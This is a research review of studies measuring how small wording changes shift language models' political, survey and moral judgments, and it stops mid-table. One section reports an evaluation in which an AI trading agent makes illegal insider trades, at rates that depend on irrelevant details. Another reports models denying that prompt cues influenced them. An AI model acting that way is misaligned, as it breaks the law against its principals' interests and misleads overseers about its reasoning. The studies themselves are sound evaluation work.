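An ordinary paraphrase changes several things at once, so it can't show which feature of a sentence moved the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore extended ProbVAA in July 2026 with rewrites that each change one feature of the grammar. Their six types, with the vaccination statement as the example, are:

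- passive: the certificate "should be able to be requested by organizers"
- it-cleft: "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request"
- wh-cleft: "What the organizers should be able to request is a vaccination certificate"
- support verb: "make a request for" instead of "request"
- negation: "should not be able to"
- opposite: "should be unable to"

The passive, cleft and support-verb rewrites keep a statement's meaning, while the negation and the opposite reverse it. Huang and colleagues tested two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models. Each prompt told the model that it was a voter and asked for a single digit from 1 to 7, and the researchers drew 30 ratings per prompt. They counted a flip only if the model took a clear stance on both versions and either changed sides when the meaning stayed the same or failed to change sides when the meaning was reversed.

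The table gives the range of flip rates across all six types. The other columns cover only the four types that keep the meaning. They show typical differences, calculated from the published variances, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Flip rate, six types | Shift from phrasing | Difference between issues | Difference on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.5–27.0% | 0.6–1.2 | 2.1–2.3 | 0.3–0.4 |
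| Gemma 3 12B | 0–19.0% | 0.5–0.9 | 1.6–1.7 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0–23.0% | 0.6–0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0–14.3% | 0.3–0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The issue affects every model's judgments more than the phrasing does, and the phrasing usually affects them more than chance does. Rewrites that reverse the meaning produced more flips than rewrites that keep it, so a flip rate like 27% mostly reflects cases where the model missed a relevant change.

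In a follow-up test, Huang and colleagues applied two rewrites to the same statement, which generally caused more inconsistent answers than one. When both rewrites kept the meaning, the 4-billion-parameter models reversed their answers on 7% to 17% of the statements and the larger models on 0% to 3%. When one rewrite reversed the meaning, so that the answer should have changed too, inconsistent answers could be much more common. Qwen3 4B failed to change sides on 48% of the statements that combined a negation with a wh-cleft.

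Changes in grammar alone rarely make the larger models switch sides on statements where they have a clear stance. This robustness partly reflects neutrality. Qwen3 14B had a clear stance in only 40% to 56% of cases, while Gemma 3 4B had one in nearly all. The larger models also gave more similar ratings to different issues. As a share of the typical difference between issues, the shift caused by an it-cleft was about 58% for the smaller Gemma model and 57% for the larger one, and 69% and 61% for the smaller and larger Qwen models. By this measure, the larger models are only slightly steadier. Part of the it-cleft's effect may be legitimate, since that form adds an implication. The support verb adds no implication but still moved ratings by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

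### Activation patching

Huang and colleagues also wanted to know where in the model a rewrite changes the answer. They used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original statement and record its activations at the last position of the prompt, just after the word "Score:". The model computes its rating from this position.
2. Run the model on the rewritten statement. At one layer, replace the activations at that position with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
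3. Compare the resulting probabilities for the digits 1 to 7 with those for the original statement, and calculate how much of the difference has disappeared.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

The measure in the third step is

restoration = 1 − (distance from the original answer after patching ÷ distance before patching)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities. If a rewrite shifts the answer by 0.8 points and patching reduces the gap to 0.2, restoration is 0.75. A value of 1 means the original answer fully returned, 0 means patching made no difference, and a negative value means patching widened the gap.

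Each layer has an attention part and a second part that processes each position separately. Huang and colleagues patched the output of each part and of the whole layer. Patching the whole layer's output restored the most, and the effect was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. Patching a single part had a much weaker effect, and in the larger models it mainly pushed the rating towards neutral. They explain that a layer's whole output carries everything the model has computed at that position so far, while each part adds only one contribution to it.

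At the very last layer, the whole output at the final position determines the rating, so replacing it must restore the original answer. The layer at which restoration begins is therefore more informative than high restoration in the late layers. If patching fails at an early layer but succeeds at a middle one, the effect of the wording probably reaches the final position somewhere in between. After an early patch, attention in the later layers can still carry the influence of the reworded statement to that position.

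Restoration shows that the replaced activations are enough to bring back the original answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the effect of the wording began there. The effect could begin at the tokens of the statement itself, which they didn't patch because the two versions often have different lengths.

The evidence on irrelevant changes also comes only from the two smaller models. The larger ones flipped too rarely on rewrites that keep the meaning, so Huang and colleagues patched them only on negations and opposites, using pairs where the model had correctly changed sides. They found similar patterns for all types of rewrite and infer that the shifts share a mechanism in the later layers. But any change in the rating has to pass through the final position, so we should expect similar patterns there even if the causes differ.

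### Opinion surveys

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) made 11 altered versions of each of 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about trust, morality and democracy. Some versions changed the question's wording with typos, synonyms or a full paraphrase. Others changed the answer options by reversing their order, removing "don't know", or adding or removing a middle option. One added a plea that the answer was very important for research, and one combined a paraphrase with reversed answer options. Nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered the original and each altered version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

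The researchers report the share of questions on which the 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the change:

| Model | Two letters swapped | Paraphrase | Paraphrase and reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 0% | 0% |

This criterion is very strict. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time would produce two identical sets of 25 answers only about 27% of the time, even if the question did not change. The low figures for the small models are partly noise, because these models also varied more when asked the same question again. Comparing perturbations within one model is safer. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of matching its original answers was 15 percentage points lower after a paraphrase than after a letter swap, a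 difference of about nine of the 62 questions.

All nine models also favored the last answer on the list. When Rupprecht and colleagues moved the first answer to the end, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it 27% more often, Llama 3.3 70B more than twice as often, and Llama 3.1 8B more than twenty times as often. These ratios can be large because a model rarely chose the answer in its original position. People also favor the last option when they hear a list read aloud, but in written surveys they tend to favor the first.

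In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) studied yes-or-no questions that a person might ask a chatbot. They had ChatGPT write 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work and education, with five paraphrases of each. Five models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature 0. DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the majority answer to about 90% of the paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B gave it to somewhat fewer.

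A rate of 90% means one different answer for every ten paraphrases, or one for every two questions. A model can also get a high rate by answering yes to almost everything. Kappa corrects for this and shows much clearer differences between the models. Between original questions and paraphrases, it was about 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and Llama. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that the way a model was trained matters more than its size, but they tested only five models and knew the size of just one, so this is mostly a guess.

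Some of the paraphrases also change the question. One original question is "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?", and one of its paraphrases asks whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who supports generous grants for poor students could answer yes to the paraphrase and no to the original. One person checked all the paraphrases, so nobody knows how many a second reader would have accepted.

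### Words that belong to one side

Unlike most of these rewordings, those in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) deliberately use politically charged terms. Ten models answered the same policy questions worded with each side's term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants", on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Swapping the terms changed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, moving towards the side that uses the term in the question.

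Because the differences run in a consistent direction, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, and people with opposing politics, each using their own vocabulary, would tend to get answers that match their own position. The change in wording is not entirely irrelevant, however. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested labels can carry assumptions, and "illegal" draws attention to a broken law. They measured a larger difference, 1.14 points, when the question came with a partisan claim, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Those versions differ in content, so a model that answers them differently may just be taking the claim into account.

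### Do people do the same?

People's answers also depend on how a question is phrased, so a model that never reacted to wording would imitate human respondents poorly. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models react to the same changes as people do. They took questions from American opinion polls and altered them in five ways known to move people's answers, such as turning a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree that...?" They also added three kinds of typos and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found to have little effect on people. They collected 50 answers to each version of 2,578 pairs of questions from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

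None of the models reproduced all five human tendencies, and all of them reacted to the typos. The most human-like model was the largest Llama 2 before its training as a chatbot. The chat versions of Llama 2, which were further trained on human feedback, reacted less than the versions without that training to the changes that sway people. But where both versions reacted to typos, the effect was on average 68% larger in the chat versions.

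Tjuatja and colleagues relied on the general direction of effects in earlier studies instead of asking people their altered questions. Some of their question pairs also differ in meaning as well as wording. For example, one pair replaces the claim that voting is a privilege that can be limited with the claim that it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden. A person could answer no to both without contradiction.

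They also found that, across the nine models, uncertainty about the original question did not consistently predict a larger change in the answer, whereas people with firm opinions are less affected by question wording. The chat models more often showed a weak relationship in the expected direction. Overall, the result fits poorly with the idea that answers change mainly where the decision margin is small. A small margin makes a reversal easier, but how strongly a rewording shifts the model toward another answer also varies from question to question, and this variation may have hidden the effect of the margin.

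In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) of the University of Bamberg directly compared people with five open models by giving both the same altered instructions. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text is and to name the emotion in it, so the results may not carry over to political opinions. Each task used a basic instruction and nine variants, with ten people per text and instruction, and 100 replies from each model.

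Li and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers moved from the basic instruction, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. These are some of the results for offensiveness:

| Change to the instruction | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| A conjunction added or changed | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 |
| Answer labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 |
| Finer or coarser answer labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 |

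People's answers shifted by about 0.3 whatever the edit was. Most of that shift, which makes people look less stable than the models, is probably sampling noise, because ten answers per text give a much rougher distribution than 100 and different people answered each version. The size of the models' shift depended heavily on the edit. Reversing the labels moved their answers several times as far as changing a conjunction did.

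Five of the nine variants had a statistically significant effect on people in the offensiveness task, including reversed labels, and three of the nine did in the emotion task, including typos in the labels. Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models, and their data support this difference in degree. But because the study compares groups of people, it can't show how often one person would change an answer after seeing a different version, which is the closest equivalent of a model's flip rate.

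### What is a model's political view?

Many answers stayed the same across wordings. In the test by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave no contradictory answers on 39 of the 62 propositions and Mistral gave none on 48. If a model agrees with a policy in one wording and disagrees in another, we could say that it has no view on that policy. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models lie somewhere between a stable persona and a collection of possible characters from which each prompt draws one, so their answers are consistent on some topics and depend on the prompt on others.

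An answer that stays the same across rewordings can still depend on the question's format. Mistral agreed with one proposition in all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed with it in all ten free-text ones. A stable answer may also be a poor guide to what the model does in other tasks. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) points out that developers can easily train a model to give a particular answer to a particular question. If they did so for the items of a well-known questionnaire, the model would pass every test of stability on them, but we would still know little about how it writes a speech on the same subject.

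A model's overall political leaning is steadier than its individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a parliamentary motion when the prompt was reworded, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were highly stable. Rewording hardly changed any model's ideological profile. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the use of the Political Compass Test on similar grounds, citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of questionnaires. This is plausible because changes to individual answers can cancel out in an average. The statement "this model leans left" can therefore be accurate on average but a poor guide to the answer that one user gets to one question.

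Ceron and colleagues use "worldview" only for a set of positions that are both stable and coherent, so a consistent lean is not enough. On statements that passed all their tests, the larger models mostly supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society. They also supported law-and-order policies usually associated with the right, and had no clear position on migration.

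Some researchers handle unstable answers by combining them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three paraphrases of each question and takes the majority answer as the model's stance. This removes some effects of wording but gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous answer, so the paper also reports the splits. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures stability alongside stance, with five direct questions and two open-ended tasks for each politician's post. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues argue that an evaluation should also record how far, and in which direction, the answer moves when the user's vocabulary or stated politics change. On this account, a model's political view is the range of answers it gives under different conditions, and a single score describes only one point in that range.

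It is unclear whether developers should try to narrow that range. Ceron and colleagues ask whether reliable political leanings are better than answers that vary. A chatbot that always gave the same opinions on contested policies would nudge millions of users in the same direction, while one whose opinions varied would nudge them according to how they phrased the question. GPT-4 avoided both problems when it declined to pick an answer on the Political Compass Test, and this was among the most stable behaviors that Röttger and colleagues observed.

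## Experiments that reword moral dilemmas

A political statement fits in one sentence, but a moral dilemma usually comes as a story, with a narrator, a setting and many details that may or may not matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how far such stories can be edited before a model changes its verdict. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, all from the first three months of 2025, so that the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote 11 edited versions of each post:

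- three surface edits, which removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added one such as the weather
- two changes of point of view, one a retelling in the third person and the other a first-person retelling without Reddit slang
- three persuasion cues against the narrator, who expressed guilt, admitted to a pattern of such behavior, or reported that friends disapproved
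- three persuasion cues for the narrator, who claimed innocence, reported that friends approved, or said the other person always acts this way

Four models judged every version once, producing 129,156 judgments. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed. Across all the edits, 12.4% of verdicts differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post.

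| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

### Surface edits and the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips after surface edits fall largely within the noise floor. That is true of the four-model average, but GPT-4.1 and Claude both exceed their noise floors. GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits against a noise floor of 3.9%, and Claude on 7.1% against 6.2%. DeepSeek and Qwen stay under their noise floors mainly because their judgments change so often even without an edit.

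Even this comparison is too lenient, because the noise floor and the flip rate are calculated differently. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original text did not all agree. The flip rate is the share on which one run of the edited text differs from the majority of those three. If a model gives its less common verdict 10% of the time, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a single run will differ from a majority of three only about 12% of the time. For posts with two plausible verdicts, calculating the noise floor in the same way as the flip rate would reduce it to between one third and two thirds of the published figure. It would then be at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1, 4.1% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen and 8.9% for DeepSeek, so only DeepSeek's flips could be due to noise alone.

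Surface edits seem to change some verdicts, though for the other three models they changed only about one to six more verdicts per hundred than noise did. Some of the edits may have removed relevant details. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. But adding an irrelevant sentence, which removes nothing, flipped slightly more verdicts (8.1%) than deleting a sentence did (7.9%), so lost information probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

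### Is a change of narrator irrelevant?

The changes in point of view had a much larger effect. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but reversed when the point of view changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva infer that models treat the point of view as a clue to what happened.

Distrust of narrators doesn't explain how the models' verdicts changed in the experiment. A careful reader might discount a narrator's own account, but that reader should then trust the same facts more when a neutral voice reports them, and should clear the main person more often. The models blamed the narrator alone less often, but they also blamed the other person alone less often, and they blamed everyone or no one more often.

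The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but the change of narrator itself may account for only about six percentage points of that. The other rewrite kept the story in the first person and only removed the Reddit language, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts.

The study also changed the instructions for both rewrites. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and used the forum's labels, such as "Not the Asshole". For the retold posts, it used labels such as "Not_At_Fault". These labels set different standards, because someone can be slightly at fault without being an asshole. Elsewhere in the study, changing only the instructions flipped more than a fifth of verdicts, so the new instructions may well account for much of the 24.3%. A cleaner experiment would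 use the same instructions and labels for every version.

Letting each side of a quarrel tell the story is a stronger test of the narrator's influence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides of a quarrel in nearly half the cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) classes siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, meaning that the judgment does not withstand the user's premises. Who is speaking can be a reason to doubt an account, but it doesn't change who was at fault. If a model tells both people they were right, at least one verdict depended on who asked, unless the model judged that neither did anything wrong.

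### Why ambiguous cases flip most

To find out which posts were most likely to flip, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the 200 originals that each model had judged 15 times. They calculated the normalized entropy of 14 of these verdicts, which is higher when the verdicts vary more, and used the remaining one as the reference for counting flips. Posts with higher entropy flipped more often. The correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and reached 0.49 for DeepSeek. In their fitted curves, the chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

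Small decision margins would explain this, but some of these flips would have happened without any edit. If the model gives only two verdicts on a post, an entropy of 0.4 means that it gives the less common one about 35% of the time, so two runs on the same text would disagree about 45% of the time. On such posts, the edits may have caused few or no extra flips. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so most of the flips there seem to come from the edits. Verdicts flip most on ambiguous posts, but the edits may have more effect on posts where the model seemed settled.

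Flip rates also varied with the type of verdict. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped 54.0% of the time and those that blamed everyone 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for blaming the narrator and 8.9% for blaming the other person. Blaming no one or everyone is a middle position, from which a model can move toward either party. The ranking is more believable than the exact rates, which are doubtful. More than half of the original verdicts blamed the other person, and with that mix the four rates would average at least 18%, not 12.4%. Another passage of the paper gives 30.2% for blaming no one.

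Of the flips caused by edits to the posts, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, so two models with similar flip rates can differ in how much their flips matter to the person asking.

### The caffeinated tea

In one post, a man writes that his girlfriend of three years often has severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. When he was making tea, she asked for an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind. This upset her because she felt judged and thought she could no longer tell him if she became anxious later. He asks whether he was wrong to question her decision.

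Three of the four models blamed no one, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. One of the edits designed to favor the narrator replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." After that edit, the three models that had blamed no one blamed him. Claude called him "paternalistic", and Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive". The verdict on this post flipped 26 times in all, and 24 of the flips changed whether he was to blame.

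Across all posts, adding self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, although it was meant to lower it. The strongest cue against the narrator, a report that other people disapproved, raised that share by 4.3 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models judge the narrator's credibility, treating self-criticism as honest and self-defense as suspicious.

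They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the edit also removed expressions of doubt and regret. They instructed Gemini to delete or replace remarks such as "Maybe I was wrong", and in one post it cut "I felt bad for blowing up". The man in the tea story originally asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision. In the edited version, he is sure that he did nothing wrong, even though she is upset. Most people would count that attitude as part of his behavior, so blaming him more may be a reasonable response to a relevant change. To separate the two explanations, one could add the claim of innocence and leave the doubts in place.

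### Changing how the model is asked

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the protocol, the way a judgment is asked for, without touching the story. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order. Another moved the instructions to the system message, a separate text in which a developer tells a model how to behave. A third sent the post with no instructions at all, and another model inferred the verdict from the reply. The flip rates on 100 unedited posts were:

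| Model | Explanation first | System message | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same thing three times, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the same instructions were moved elsewhere in the prompt. With 100 posts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this is still far above the rate of change from repeating an identical prompt. The models also blamed everyone or no one more often when they had to explain first (20.5% of cases) than when they gave the verdict first (15.2%).

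Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any edit to the story, but their samples exaggerate the difference. The protocol test used equal numbers of posts with each of four verdicts. As a result, about a quarter of its posts had the most stable verdict, blaming the other person, compared with more than half in the full collection. A fair comparison would apply the surface edits and the protocol changes to the same posts.

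The 55% average flip rate without instructions is the least reliable number. On a sample of 59 replies, the model that inferred the verdicts agreed with one human rater on 47.5% of them and with the other on 55.9%. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator, and the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell clearly, from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. This may be appropriate, since sharing a story is different from asking for a verdict, but a benchmark that forces verdicts can be a poor guide to how models will respond to a troubled user.

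### Reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether models give steadier verdicts when they reason before answering. They ran four reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation first, under the three protocols that ask for a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6%, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, in 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

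The written deliberations may partly explain why the gains were so small. In a model's classification of 9,819 of them, 58.3% took a side within the first third of the analysis, before weighing both parties. Only 28.4% contained a check that could plausibly have changed the conclusion. When a model did some form of checking under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did none. Different models tended to recheck the same posts, which were probably the hard ones, so this gap doesn't show that checking causes instability.

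Checking may also help less with moral questions than with arithmetic, where it can reveal an error. Thinking again about a dispute often brings up another consideration, and which one comes up may depend on chance.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking switched on and off. Every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased dilemmas. Thinking did not help here either, and Claude and DeepSeek went from ten without it to nine with it. These results are encouraging, but ten pairs are very few. A model that changes its verdict on one pair in five would still get a perfect score about 11% of the time. Claude also used an average of only 33 thinking tokens, so its results hardly test long deliberation.

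### The insider-trading test

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) put the model itself in a position to do wrong, whereas the model in the Reddit study only comments on someone else's behavior. Their paper, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, published by the Aithos Foundation on November 26, 2025, uses a well-known scenario in which an AI trading agent works for a company close to bankruptcy and receives a tip about a secret merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal. They wrote 36 variations with different names, punctuation, formatting or wording, and ran each one 300 times on seven models.

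Llama 3.3 70B reacted strongly to the name of the company it worked for:

| Company | Runs with an illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

With 300 runs per name, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about six points, not 45. A company's name is not a good reason to break the law, so this is among the clearest cases of an irrelevant change altering a decision. Across all the variations, the spread was 70 to 88 points for Llama, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. Changes in wording had the largest effects, although some full rewrites also changed small details, such as turning a 7% loss into an 8% loss.

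The four models that traded illegally did so more often on the original text, which had been public since 2023, than on variations with different names and wording. A follow-up from Aithos, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, tested 200 new versions of different lengths. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in more than 85% of runs on the published text and Qwen 3 in about 31%, but both almost never did so on much shorter versions. Aithos suspects that these models learned the behavior from copies of the scenario in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because some models whose training data predates the scenario also did worst on the published text or versions of similar length. Much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure on the agent, which would be a relevant change.

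### Why a constant zero is weak evidence

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the illegal trade under every wording, and Claude Sonnet 4 also refused in all 200 versions of the follow-up. This is reassuring about insider trading, but it is weak evidence of how these models handle other dilemmas.

A flip rate of zero means only that no edit overcame the model's decision margin on that question. Insider trading is plainly illegal, so a model that has learned to refuse illegal trades will have a wide margin whatever the company is called. A model trained on this scenario could also have a wide margin. Since the test counted only illegal trades, a model that refused to trade at all would score zero too.

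Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, wrote three new dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In the first, an agent detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In the second, it can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it must decide whether to answer a question about data policies or just send a link. Each dilemma had five levels of severity, such as a larger spill, and five paraphrases at each level that kept the same numbers. They gave each version to nine frontier models, 100 times per model.

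At a single level of severity, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of a given choice by up to 99 percentage points. This was the largest change in 135 comparisons, but each version was run 100 times, so it can't be a sampling accident. More importantly, a model that did well on one dilemma did not reliably do well on another, which is direct evidence against inferring general robustness from one scenario.

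Libert and colleagues go further and suggest that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of system that can be aligned with a set of values. Three dilemmas are weak evidence for this claim. They chose cases where both options are defensible, so we should expect narrow margins. The insider-trading results suggest that some models give very steady answers when one option is clearly wrong.

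### Cues that push in opposite directions

If a user says "I personally would prefer to save" one group of people, it is unclear how much weight a model should give that wish. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* partly avoids this problem by testing every cue in both directions, because the wish should presumably carry the same weight whether the user prefers to save left-handed or right-handed people.

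In the main task, models chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The researchers posed each choice without a cue, with a cue favoring one group, and with the same cue favoring the other. They used seven kinds of cue, including emotional appeals, a supposed survey, and three examples in which the favored group was saved. They also adapted BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. The models came from five families and included GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2.

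| Task | Average shift from a cue | Shift on repetition | Significant effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one of two age groups 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about which group a "helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favor changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named. On the first two tasks, in about 40% of the cases where a model showed no detectable preference without a cue, cues still pushed it more easily one way than the other.

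A cue backfires when it moves choices away from the group it favors. In the first two tasks, about three quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 without reasoning were backfires, while cues hardly ever backfired on DeepSeek in BBQ. When a cue backfires on models that do reason, their written reasoning often mentions fairness or discrimination, as if they were overcorrecting for an improper request. Backfiring is not a sign of stability, because a model that ignored the cue would make the same choices at the same rate as without it.

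When the researchers asked afterwards about the cue, the models identified it but denied that it had affected them in 78% of the trials where it had backfired. Many of these denials could be correct, because if a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 70%, most of the individual choices would have been the same without it. The models failed to report the shift across many trials, but no single answer can reveal that shift.

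Reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, users' preferences and role-play by 65% on average in the choice of whom to save, and by less on BBQ. But it more than tripled the effect of the three examples on both tasks. The models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. This is a sensible way to read examples in most prompts, but it means that reasoning offers little protection against biased examples.

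### Changes that should matter

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a model ignores a relevant change. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 short moral scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

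| Scenario and altered version | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

On average, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. Llama 3.1 70B's changed by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama trained on millions of answers from psychology experiments, by 1.25. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the original and altered scenarios had a correlation of 0.99, even though the edits were relevant. A model may have corrected "mosquito" as a mistake, despite instructions that strange words were not errors. That explanation is less plausible for "rightfully convicted", which isn't a strange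 phrase.

These models are small or old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested whether the decisions of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stay the same when only the wording changes and respond when the values change, using medical cases in which values conflict. The researchers paraphrased the phrases that express those values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. Decisions flipped in fewer than 9% of trials on average, compared with 3% when they repeated the same text. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rate near 9% would be almost three times the rate for repetition, so wording may still have a small effect. The flip rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed a value, for example by making a patient prefer treatment B instead of treatment A.

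## Experiments that add meaningless or irrelevant text

Adding meaningless text to a question leaves the question unchanged, whereas rewording it can change its meaning even when the tester is careful. Zhang and colleagues tested models this way in July 2026. They made up 10,000 words, each a random string of three to eight letters, and left out strings that are common in English. They then composed ten passages from these words, each about 10,000 tokens, or some 21,000 characters, long. A typical passage begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa".

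The researchers sent the model each passage as a separate message before the question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and SimpleQA (short factual questions, such as which team came second in a football group). The researchers used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Eight models answered the questions with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

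### Small changes on average, large ones on single questions

The table gives each model's range across the four benchmarks, in percentage points. Estimated sampling noise has been subtracted from both instability (the average size of the change per question) and the loss in the worst tenth of questions.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
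| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4–4.9 | 4.3–12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3–6.2 | 7.4–26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0–5.6 | 5.4–22.7 |
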